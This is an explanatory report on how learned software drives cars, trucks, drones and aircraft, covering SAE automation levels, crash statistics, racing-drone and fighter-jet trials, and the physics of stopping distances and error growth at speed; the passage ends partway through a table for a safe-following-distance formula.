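# AI control of fast, dangerous vehicles and machines, and the small margins for error

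## What is being automated, and who is in control

Automated vehicles are machines that software steers, accelerates and brakes for part or all of a journey. They include passenger cars, heavy trucks, the haul trucks that carry ore out of open-pit mines, trains, drones and aircraft. Much of this automation is decades old and follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, and trains and airliners still run mostly that way. Cars, trucks and many drones now depend on learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on data, to recognise what is around them. In a growing number of cars, learned software also chooses the path.

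These machines differ in size, but they all carry a lot of energy. A two-tonne car at 108 kilometres an hour has about 900 kilojoules of kinetic energy, and a 36-tonne truck at the same speed has eighteen times as much. People are usually close by, as passengers, workers or pedestrians. A mine operator can keep most people out with fences, which isn't possible in a city. The machines also require decisions within fractions of a second, since the same car travels three metres in a tenth of a second. The error margin is the time or distance between an error and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm.

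### How a learned driving system works

The standard vocabulary for road vehicles comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International. Its central term, the "dynamic driving task", covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing the destination or route. An automated driving system, or ADS, is hardware and software that does the whole task, normally within stated conditions, without a person watching.

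*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules, each passing its result to the next. For example, as a car comes up behind a cyclist who is about to pass a parked van, its cameras record the scene. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar measures distance and closing speed. Wheel sensors, motion sensors and a satellite receiver track the car's own movement, and software compares all of this with a stored map to work out the car's position in its lane.

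Perception software then turns the raw signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds: a bicycle 25 metres ahead, a stationary van, open road to the left. Prediction software forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van, though the van's door might open first. Planning software picks a trajectory based on those forecasts, perhaps slowing to let the cyclist clear the van. Control software converts the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second.

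Developers like this arrangement because each module has a clear technical job, and an engineer can usually trace a failure to one of them. But errors can pass from one module to the next. If perception merges the cyclist with the van, then prediction, planning and control may all work correctly from false information. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on motion planning, lists this accumulation of errors among the weaknesses of modular designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module may also do well on detection scores that have little bearing on planning. For example, a detector can earn as much credit for finding a car parked behind a fence as for finding a child at the kerb.

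The alternative approach is end-to-end learning, in which a single network takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration, or a short planned path. Training adjusts every part of the network together to improve the final driving. Early versions were black boxes that engineers found hard to debug, but most modern ones keep some internal structure. UniAD, an influential example, has recognisable parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all trained around the planning goal. Guan and colleagues therefore argue that the real difference between the two approaches is what the training optimises, since both can contain an intermediate picture of the scene. Engineers can inspect that picture in a modern network, although the planning part may also use internal signals that the picture leaves out.

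Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases in training such networks. In the imitation phase, the network learns to predict how human drivers used the wheel and pedals, based on the camera images. The resulting driving is competent and feels natural in common situations but is weak in rare ones, because the recordings contain few examples of them. In the reinforcement phase, developers score the network's driving on outcomes such as safety margin and smoothness, often in simulated emergencies too dangerous to stage, and adjust the network towards higher scores. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect this second phase to make the network drive better than humans. They base this expectation on what the training rewards, and they concede that poorly designed rewards and unrealistic simulators can limit the gains on real roads.

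### Why there is no complete specification

For a lift or a railway signal, engineers can write a specification of what the machine must do in every state it can reach, and a tester can check the machine against it. Nobody has such a specification for driving. The range of situations on open roads has no practical limit, which is why hand-written rules ran into difficulty. Engineers also cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, so developers supply labelled examples in place of a definition.

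A modular design reduces the problem but does not remove it. Engineers can specify the format and timing of what passes between modules and score each module separately, but good scores do not prove that the vehicle drives safely. In an end-to-end network, even what passes between internal stages is learned in training. With both designs, developers and regulators resort to comparing the system with human drivers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the first global regulation for automated driving systems, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, requires them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The regulation also requires compliance with traffic rules, audited safety management and monitoring after deployment. A competent human driver is a sensible standard, but it does not specify the correct response to each situation.

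Comparison with recorded human driving is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers often score a planner by its displacement error, the average distance between the positions it proposes and the positions the human driver's car actually took:

error = (1/T) × Σ ‖pₜ − hₜ‖

Here pₜ is the proposed position at time step t, hₜ is the recorded one, and T is the number of steps. The score ignores direction, so half a metre towards an empty verge gets the same score as half a metre towards an oncoming truck. The recording also doesn't change in response to the planner's output. On a real road, a small deviation puts the car somewhere the human drivers in the training data seldom went, the planner's next output is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. Guan and colleagues conclude that displacement scores alone provide limited evidence of safety, and they favour tests in which the planner's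 choices affect the situations it faces next. A developer has to combine such tests with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### The levels of automation

SAE International strongly discourages the word "control" in this setting because engineers, lawyers and the public each mean something different by it. It is more useful to ask who must notice the machine's errors and who must act on them. The answers differ across the six SAE levels.

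| Level | Who steers and sets speed | Who must notice an error | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3 | System | System; the person in reserve must also notice obvious vehicle failures, such as a burst tyre | Person in reserve, usually after a request |
| 4 | System, within stated conditions | System | System |
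| 5 | System, wherever a typical driver could manage | System | System |

The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2, which SAE International labels "partial driving automation", is better known as driver assistance. The car may steer itself for an hour, but the driver must watch throughout and catch mistakes that come without warning. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, states the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". This applies even to the newest products, sometimes marketed as "L2++", which can drive a whole city trip while the driver supervises. SAE International does not recognise fractional or qualified levels, because they blur this division of roles.

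At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must respond to a request to take over, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after making the request. At Level 4 the person may sleep. From Level 3 upwards the system monitors its own performance. If it fails to detect an error it has made, it sends no request, and nobody is responsible under the scheme for noticing the error.

Manufacturers assign an automation level according to what they designed the system to do, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still officially the backup driver. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a system's level. The levels also don't rank safety or sophistication. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades on courses where barriers keep everything else out, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem.

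### Operating conditions and the minimal risk condition

A level therefore means little without the system's operational design domain, the engineering term for the roads, speeds, weather, hours and other limits within which it is meant to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle for use only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 have to enforce such limits themselves, and some limits are much easier to enforce than others. A system can use a clock to determine whether it is night, but it has to interpret sensor data to judge whether a row of cones closes the lane ahead.

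Three cars operated by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the department cited repeated incursions despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the recent incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, but continued its service on surface streets.

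When a Level 4 system leaves its operating conditions or suffers a serious fault, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash. The car might pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights. If there is no shoulder, it might stop in its lane, where the risk is still not negligible. A Level 3 system may manage this in some circumstances but cannot guarantee it, so a person must stay ready to take over. The problem is harder for aircraft because an aeroplane has no safe stopped state until it lands, although a small drone can hover until its battery runs low.

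### Kinds of supervisor

A supervisor is a person, inside the machine or remote, who is expected to notice errors and intervene. The most familiar example is the owner in the driver's seat of a Level 2 car, who usually has no special training for this role.

An employed safety driver does similar work, but as a trained member of staff watching a system that is still under test. A Level 4 design remains Level 4 with a test driver aboard, although a human is there to catch its mistakes. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that, after the California order, Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists. When Tesla launched its robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put the safety driver in the passenger seat and had remote staff who could watch and potentially intervene.

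People often confuse remote assistance with remote driving. In remote assistance, a vehicle that meets a situation it cannot handle sends a request, and a person elsewhere supplies information or suggests a path. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. The assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The automated system does all the driving, and the assistant cannot guard against an error that doesn't trigger a request. A remote driver, by contrast, watches the road and works the steering and brakes in real time over a data link, with authority to overrule the system. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation, because a human is driving.

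A driverless car may have no supervisor between requests for help. Its passengers have no duty to watch the road, even if they have a button that stops the car.

The SAE scheme covers only road vehicles, but the same question is reasonably useful for classifying the other machines. An airline crew watching an autopilot is in a similar position to a Level 2 driver, but has far more training and, at cruising height, usually more time to react. A pilot who flies a drone by radio is in effect a remote driver.

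### Deployment in late 2026

Waymo operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In September it completed about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Zoox and Motional sell driverless rides in Las Vegas, while Tesla's public service in San Francisco still carries an operator (Robocab Radar, 2026, *Driverless taxis in Los Angeles*). Driverless trucks from Aurora, Kodiak AI and PlusAI are now routine enough that freight carriers have a new tool for logging automated stretches without counting the hours against any driver (AIAIAI.FYI, *Self-driving & robotaxis*). Driver assistance is far more common than driverless taxis or trucks. IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, describes Level 2 systems as widely available, Level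 3 vehicles as very rare and Level 5 vehicles as not yet in existence (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

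## Why fast machines were handed to learned systems early

Long before the deployments of 2026, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) forecast that transport would probably be among the first fields in which the general public would have to trust an AI system with a critical task. They also expected a vehicle to be most people's first experience of an AI system with a physical body, and therefore to strongly influence public opinion of AI. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project at Stanford University.

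The case for starting with vehicles rested on the number of road deaths, the limits of human drivers, the cost of employing them, the supply of data and a long history of automatic control. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and several apply better to mines or drones than to cars.

### Road deaths and the 94% figure

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization announcement *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). Road injuries are the leading cause of death among people aged 5 to 29. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). It estimates 16,750 deaths for the first half of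 2026, a rate of 1.02 (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*).

These numbers are a good reason to spend heavily on road safety, but not by themselves a reason to favour learned driving. The global death rate fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, while the world's roads gained more than a billion motor vehicles. Driverless cars were far too rare to explain the fall. WHO recommends a "safe system" approach, which assumes people will always make mistakes and uses road design, vehicle standards and speed limits to keep those mistakes survivable. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) puts 92% of deaths in low- and middle-income countries, but driverless taxis began elsewhere, with Waymo building its service in US cities.

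Advocates of automation also relied on the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from a survey that NHTSA ran from July 2005 to December 2007. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes involving light vehicles, weighted to represent about 2.19 million crashes nationwide. For each crash, they normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) reports that they assigned this reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, give or take 2.2 percentage points. Vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons each accounted for about 2%.

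The same document warns against treating the critical reason as the crash's cause or a finding of fault, since it is often only the last failure in a chain. If a driver speeds over a hill on a wide, straight road that encourages speeding, finds stopped traffic and brakes too late on worn tyres, an investigator may well record a driver error because the late braking came last. A lower speed limit, a warning sign or better tyres might also have prevented the crash, but the 94% figure would not reflect any of these. The survey was also likely to miss faults inside the vehicles, since investigators mostly inspected only the outside.

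The misreading is older than the 2015 document. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2013) traced an earlier version, 93%, to NHTSA's 2008 report on the same survey. That report did not state the percentage, but readers could calculate it from the totals. After 2015, the US Department of Transportation and state agencies restated the finding as 94% of serious crashes being "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles, as Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports. They added the word "serious" themselves, although the survey sampled crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away, many of which cause no serious injuries.

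Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport disasters. In a Streetsblog interview, *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy objected that attributing 94% of serious US crashes to human error excuses road designers, carmakers and regulators. Homendy said that after NHTSA put the figure on its automated vehicles page, people in the industry used it to argue that their cars would simply fix the problem. NHTSA removed the figure in January 2022, days after Homendy criticised it publicly. It still circulates, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) repeats it as an estimate.

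The survey's breakdown of driver errors is more useful. The percentages below are shares of the crashes that investigators attributed to drivers, and the last column lists a comparable failure in an automated system.

| Driver error | Share | Examples | Comparable machine failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Inattention, distraction, not looking properly | Missing an object or mistaking what it is |
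| Decision | 33% | Driving too fast for conditions, misjudging a gap | A wrong forecast of what another road user will do |
| Performance | 11% | Overcorrecting, poor directional control | Braking or steering badly on a slippery surface |
| Non-performance | 7% | Falling asleep | A computer or sensor that stops working |
| Other | 8% | | |

An automated system does not send text messages or fall asleep, and its developers can make it keep to the speed limit, so it would probably avoid many of these crashes. But the survey gives no estimate of how many, and it has no information on new crashes that a machine might cause in situations a human would have handled. The crash rates of deployed fleets are much better evidence on both points.

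### Reaction time and fatigue

Machines react faster than people. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports a delay of 40 milliseconds between sensing and action for its racing drone, against an average of 220 milliseconds for expert human pilots. At 22 metres a second, the drone travels about 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220 milliseconds. Drivers who aren't expecting a hazard will usually react more slowly than a racing pilot in full concentration.

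A short delay helps only if the machine has correctly identified what is around it. If perception software takes a second to distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost at the roadside, the controller's 40-millisecond delay makes little difference. The racing drone had to recognise only one kind of object, a square gate, and it had a map of where the gates were.

Fatigue is a smaller factor in the survey than people might expect. NHTSA reports that investigators judged 7% of the drivers fatigued and 68% not fatigued, with the rest in neither group. Among crashes with a driver-related critical reason, 3.2% involved a driver who was sleepy or asleep. These shares may be too low, because investigators have no equivalent of a breath test for tiredness. The fatigue argument for automation is strongest for long-haul trucks and night shifts. It is weak for driver assistance, which gives people less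 to do but still requires them to stay alert. Experiments on supervisors test how well people manage this.

### Labour cost and dangerous work

The economic motive is clearest in open-pit mining. Haul trucks run day and night, so a mine needs several drivers for each truck. If the mine is remote, its operator may also have to fly those drivers in and house them. A driverless truck needs no shift changes or meal breaks. It also has nobody in the cab if it slides off a ramp or hits another truck.

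Mines are much easier to automate than cities because the operator controls who enters and can fit all other vehicles with location transmitters. Driverless haul trucks were in regular service by the late 2000s, relying mainly on satellite positioning and mapped routes. Their use is therefore good evidence that companies wanted to remove drivers, but weak evidence that learned control was ready.

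On public roads, automation saves money only when no employee has to watch each vehicle. A robotaxi with a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, because the company pays for both the driver and the equipment. Driver assistance saves no wages. Freight carriers also gain from driverless trucks because the trucks can keep moving when the law would require a human driver to rest.

The argument about removing people from danger is also weaker on the road, because a driverless taxi still carries passengers and passes cyclists and pedestrians. More than half of the people who die on the world's roads are not in a car. Removing the driver protects one person, and everyone else is safer only if the machine drives better than the driver did.

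WHO estimates that crashes cost most countries 3% of their gross domestic product. Most of that cost falls on victims, employers, insurers and health services. This gives governments a reason to welcome safer vehicles, but robotaxi companies earn their money from fares, so saving on drivers' wages probably mattered more to investors.

### Recorded data and earlier automation

Driving produces training data as a by-product. A car with cameras records the road ahead and how the driver responds, so an ordinary commute yields thousands of examples without anyone labelling them by hand. Some outcomes, such as a collision or a drift out of lane, are known at once, whereas a hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Stone and colleagues argued that smartphones and cheaper, more accurate sensors had produced far more transport data than existed in 2000, and that self-driving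 cars would have been impossible without that data.

The supply of driving data is uneven, though, because emergencies are rare. At the 2025 US rate, drivers cover about 91 million miles for each death. Driving is also harder to measure than it appears, because it has no complete specification. A developer can count collisions but has a harder time scoring whether a car gave a nervous cyclist enough room.

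Vehicles also had a long history of automatic control. Autopilots held aircraft on course before digital computers existed, and driverless metros were carrying passengers by the 1980s. In 1956, General Motors showed the Firebird II, which it called an autonomous concept car, according to Institutional Investor's *For Autonomous Vehicles, 2016 Was a Breakthrough Year*. This history probably made self-driving cars easier for passengers and regulators to accept. But metro builders keep people off the track, air traffic controllers keep airliners apart, and autopilots and driverless metros follow rules that engineers wrote. Their good record therefore does not show that a neural network would be safe on an open street.

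### Racing drones

Drone racing is an almost perfect example of a measurable task. Pilots fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates, using headsets that show live video from an onboard camera. The fastest finisher wins, the physics is simple enough to simulate, and nobody is aboard. Researchers could therefore test learned control at the limits of the machine without risking a life.

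Kaufmann and colleagues built a drone called Swift and raced it against three human champions. Swift carried a camera and motion sensors and did all its computing on board. One neural network found the corners of the gates in the camera images. Conventional software combined their positions with the motion data to estimate the drone's position and speed, and a second, small network turned the estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.

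The researchers trained the second network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, rewarding it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. A network trained only in an idealised simulator flew poorly in reality, so the researchers flew the drone around the actual track while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. They measured how its real sensor readings and movements differed from the simulated ones, added those differences to the simulator and continued training.

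Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. After the human pilots had practised for a week, Swift won 15 of 25 races against them: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also recorded the fastest race, by half a second. Because the sample is small, a 95% confidence interval for Swift's win rate would run from about 39% to 79%, even if each race were an independent trial with fixed odds. The result is strong evidence that Swift could compete with champions, but only weak evidence that it was better than them.

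Swift's losses are more informative about safety. It lost ten of 25 races. Four losses followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two Swift was slower. Swift had no information about the other drone and always flew for the fastest expected time, even with a clear lead, when a human pilot would often slow down to avoid a crash. The researchers had not trained it to recover after a crash, and Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that a change in lighting could make its perception fail. Losing eight of 25 races to crashes is tolerable only where the worst outcome is a broken drone.

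In April 2025, two outside organisers, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League, set stricter conditions for drone races in Abu Dhabi. They supplied the drones, each with a single camera, and allowed no motion-capture system or precise measurement of the track. The track had 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. A team from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) won both the time trial for AI teams and the knockout tournament against humans.

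*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning design. One network picked out the gates in each image, and the software worked out the drone's position by comparing them with the gates' known shape. A control network with three layers of 64 neurons then sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) traces this AI to work in one of its own laboratories. Researchers originally developed such control networks for landing spacecraft.

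TU Delft's drone reached 28.23 metres a second, or about 100 kilometres an hour. It finished its first two knockout heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while its human opponents recorded no time. Neither the drone nor the human pilot recorded a time in the final, but TU Delft still won the title. Two human pilots racing for a lower place finished in 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. Two other AI entries recorded no time in their quarter-finals and lost to humans, so the tournament showed what one team had achieved rather than what AI drones could generally do.

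The TU Delft team trained several control networks and found that the faster ones were less reliable. Its most dependable network completed 38 of 43 flights. The one that won the time trial completed 5 of 7, and both crashes happened when violent manoeuvres pushed the motion sensors past their limit. The team's simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from images. A developer who trusts a simulator because it predicts speed well could therefore badly misjudge safety.

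The winning drone also could not detect other aircraft. In a separate race among four AI drones, it took off first, caught up with slower drones that were a lap behind, flew into one of them and finished third.

Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim won the next championship final, in 2026, beating a drone from TII Racing, the team of an Abu Dhabi research institute, in a best-of-nine match. According to DroneDJ, the two had won four races each when the drone clipped a gate in the last race and failed to recover. DroneDJ credits human instinct for the result, but a five-to-four score is weak evidence for that explanation. The crash does show that hitting a gate could still decide a race three years after the Swift paper.

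Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked on the other weakness, collisions between drones. They gave each drone the relative position and velocity of every competitor and trained it in simulated races against varied opponents, including earlier versions of itself and drones that ignored all others. In about 64,000 simulated four-drone races, these drones had half as many collisions as drones trained alone, but their average lap took 4.96 seconds instead of 4.93.

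Drones trained alone all chose the same fast line, and when four copies raced each other, they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. They still won the most mixed simulated races, because they were fastest whenever they survived. A developer who measured only wins would have picked the more dangerous system. Even drones with the improved training completed on average only 56% of the race before crashing when eight flew together, twice the number in training.

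The team also raced the new drones against Marvin Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the drone always finished, while Schaepper completed an average of 53% of the distance. In four races against three drones at once, the drones averaged 92% and Schaepper 58%. Schaepper had flown every solo trial without a crash, so Geles and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure led him to take more risks. This explanation is plausible but rests on nine races by one pilot.

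The comparison was also uneven, because the drones got the position of everything from motion-capture cameras, while Schaepper had only a video feed. A car must work out where other road users are from its own sensors. *MonoRace* shows that fast flight is possible without external tracking, and *On Your Own* (2025) describes another professional-level racing drone for arenas that lack it. But both still benefit from the other simplifications of a race, where the gates stay still, everyone flies in the same direction, and no pedestrians enter the course.

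### The X-62A fighter tests

The US Air Force tested learned control with people on board the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that can fly under experimental software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 test flights with AI agents in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The agents flew simulated dogfights, and in September 2023 they faced an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

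The team approached the dangerous part gradually. According to an Air Force officer quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the jets began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and ended by flying nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a speed at which an aircraft covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds. Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit to monitor it and switch between AI agents, and Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to take over the flying.

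This is an impressive result, but 21 flights are too few to establish reliability. A system that needed rescuing on one flight in ten would still have about an 11% chance of completing 21 flights without a rescue. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the series, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, so the flights tested each version only briefly.

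The dogfights are evidence that trained pilots and engineers can test this kind of AI safely when they increase the difficulty in steps. Edwards Air Force Base makes a broader claim, describing them as proof that an aircraft can use it safely. A test range has controlled airspace, briefed participants and an opponent who also wants to avoid a real collision. Actual combat and everyday commuting have none of these conditions.

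### Earlier uses and missed forecasts

Vehicles were among the first dangerous uses of AI, but less dangerous uses came earlier. Learned software was filtering spam and recommending films long before it drove passengers. By 2021, when AI100 published its next report, some smartphones and office buildings used face recognition to control access. Developers could release such products while they still made frequent mistakes, because a bad film recommendation wastes an evening at most. Stone and colleagues had limited their forecast to critical tasks, so these cases don't contradict it.

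Forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive were much less accurate. In December 2016 Institutional Investor reported that Ford and BMW had promised to develop road-ready self-driving cars within five years. The ride-hailing company Lyft said most of its rides would be in fully self-driving cars by 2021. Ride-hailing companies had a motive to replace drivers, who take a share of every fare.

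In early 2021 Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary. Its larger rival Uber had already given up its own unit and invested $400 million in Aurora, which now runs driverless trucks. Potomac Institute's *Autonomous Vehicles* attributes both decisions to disillusionment with the delays and cost of development. When the United Nations forum adopted its global rules in June 2026, UN News noted that the early predictions of widespread automated driving, made a decade before, had not come true.

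Stone and colleagues made a similar mistake in 2016, when they wrote that autonomous transport would soon be commonplace. They expected city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work as a result. Their forecast about trust has been more accurate than their timing. People in some US cities can now order a driverless car, but most people who use automated driving in 2026 still have to watch the road.

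## How speed uses up the margin for error

Speed shrinks the margin for error whether a person or a machine is driving, because the vehicle travels farther before the driver reacts and then needs more distance to brake.

### Stopping distance

The distance a vehicle needs in order to stop is the reaction distance plus the braking distance:

stopping distance = vt + v²/2a

v is the speed, t is the time before the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration after that. Braking distance grows with the square of speed because the brakes must remove the vehicle's kinetic energy, ½mv², and a constant braking force removes the same amount of energy in each metre. The table uses a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is a hard stop on a dry road.

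| Speed | Reaction distance (0.5 s) | Reaction distance (1.5 s) | Braking distance | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | 3.8 m | 11.4 m | 4.1 m | 7.9 m or 15.5 m |
| 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 14.5 m | 43.6 m | 60.3 m | 75 m or 104 m |

The higher speed is 3.8 times the lower one, but the braking distance is almost 15 times as long. Fast reactions also make a smaller proportional difference at high speed. Reacting in 0.5 seconds instead of 1.5 roughly halves the stopping distance on a side street but cuts it by only 28% on a motorway. On ice, where deceleration might be 1 m/s², braking from 65 mph takes more than 420 metres, so a computer's faster reactions hardly shorten the stopping distance.

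A small difference in speed can also determine how hard a vehicle hits something. Suppose a child steps out 7.9 metres ahead of a car, and the system reacts in half a second. At 17 mph, the car just stops in time. At 25 mph, it travels 5.6 metres before it starts to brake and is still moving at about 21 mph when it reaches the child.

### Impact speed and the risk of death

In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) used 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over to estimate how much such differences matter. Severe crashes are over-represented in the two databases they used, so they reweighted the cases to match national figures. They then fitted a curve relating injury to impact speed, adjusting for the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle's front end.

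IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) gives a struck pedestrian's risk of death as 1% at 20 mph, 19% at 35 mph and over 80% at 50 mph. Monfort and Mueller find that the risk reaches 50% at 42 mph. Between 20 and 35 mph, the vehicle's kinetic energy triples, while the risk of death rises nineteenfold. Serious injury becomes likely at lower speeds than death does, with a risk of 18% at 20 mph and 67% at 35 mph.

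The risk of serious injury also depends on the vehicle's shape. As impact speed rises from 15 to 35 mph, the risk rises from 9% to 52% for a car of median height and from 11% to 91% for a median pickup truck. The curve for deaths is less certain than these figures suggest because the sample is small. An older US estimate, based on 1990s crashes, put the 10% risk of death at 24 mph, while Monfort and Mueller put it at 31 mph, though the two curves nearly agree at higher speeds.

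### Sensor range and the time budget

A vehicle can respond only to what it has detected, so its sensors limit how fast it can safely go. Suppose a car's software can reliably recognise a tyre in the road from 100 metres away. At 65 mph, the car would reach the tyre in 3.4 seconds without braking. It needs 60 metres to brake to a stop, which leaves 40 metres, or 1.4 seconds, for everything that has to happen before braking begins.

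As an illustration, engineers might budget 0.3 seconds for the system to capture and interpret the images, 0.1 seconds to choose a response and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up force. The total is 0.6 seconds, which leaves a margin for error of about 0.8 seconds. If rain reduces the deceleration to 5 m/s², braking takes 84 metres and leaves only 0.54 seconds for these steps, so the car cannot stop in time even though every component works as designed.

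Developers can't simply shorten the processing time, because the software often needs several readings to be sure of what it has detected. If it estimates another car's speed from two positions measured a tenth of a second apart, a half-metre error in the distance between them makes the speed wrong by 5 m/s. Measuring over half a second cuts the error to 1 m/s, but a car at 65 mph travels 14.5 metres in that time.

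In a city, obstructions usually matter more than sensor range. A lidar that can detect a pedestrian 200 metres away is no help if the pedestrian is behind a parked van.

### How small errors grow

Automated vehicles correct their course many times a second, so a single small error need not matter. The danger depends on whether each correction shrinks the error or enlarges it. A simple model of a car's sideways distance from its intended path is

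eₖ₊₁ = λeₖ + δ

where eₖ is the distance at step k, δ is the new error that perception adds at each step, and λ is the share of the old error left after the correction. Suppose the car makes ten corrections a second and δ is one centimetre. If λ is 0.9, the car settles about 10 centimetres off its path. If λ is 1, it is 30 centimetres off after three seconds and continues to drift. If λ is 1.1, it is 1.6 metres off after three seconds. A typical car in a motorway lane has about 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it would cross the line after 2.4 seconds.

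λ can rise above 1 when a learned planner strays from its training data. Delay can have the same effect. A controller that steers according to an old measurement may overcorrect, and the faster the car is moving, the further it has travelled since that measurement.

Frequent correction does not help with a constant bias. If the perception software places the lane 30 centimetres too far to the right, the controller will keep the car 30 centimetres too far to the right and measure no error. A biased estimate of direction is worse because the car keeps drifting farther off course. With an uncorrected error of one degree, the car uses up its 0.85-metre margin in 6.4 seconds at 17 mph and in 1.7 seconds at 65 mph. A supervisor might well catch the drift at 17 mph, but at 65 mph there is little time even for someone already watching the road. Experiments on takeover times suggest that distracted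 people need longer.

### A formula for following distance

The arithmetic so far concerns stationary obstacles. A vehicle can follow a moving car more closely, because the car in front also needs some distance to stop. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, turned this into a rule that engineers could prove safe. Their wider model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care as a set of mathematical constraints on driving.

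The rule covers the worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at the lowest rate the model permits. The minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½a₁ρ² + (v + a₁ρ)²/2a₂ − u²/2a₃

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum gap between the cars | To be calculated |
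| v | Speed of the rear car | 30 m/s |
| u | Speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s or 1.5 s |
| a₁ | Maximum acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| a₂ | Minimum braking of the rear car after the response time | 6 m/s² |
| a₃ | Maximum braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

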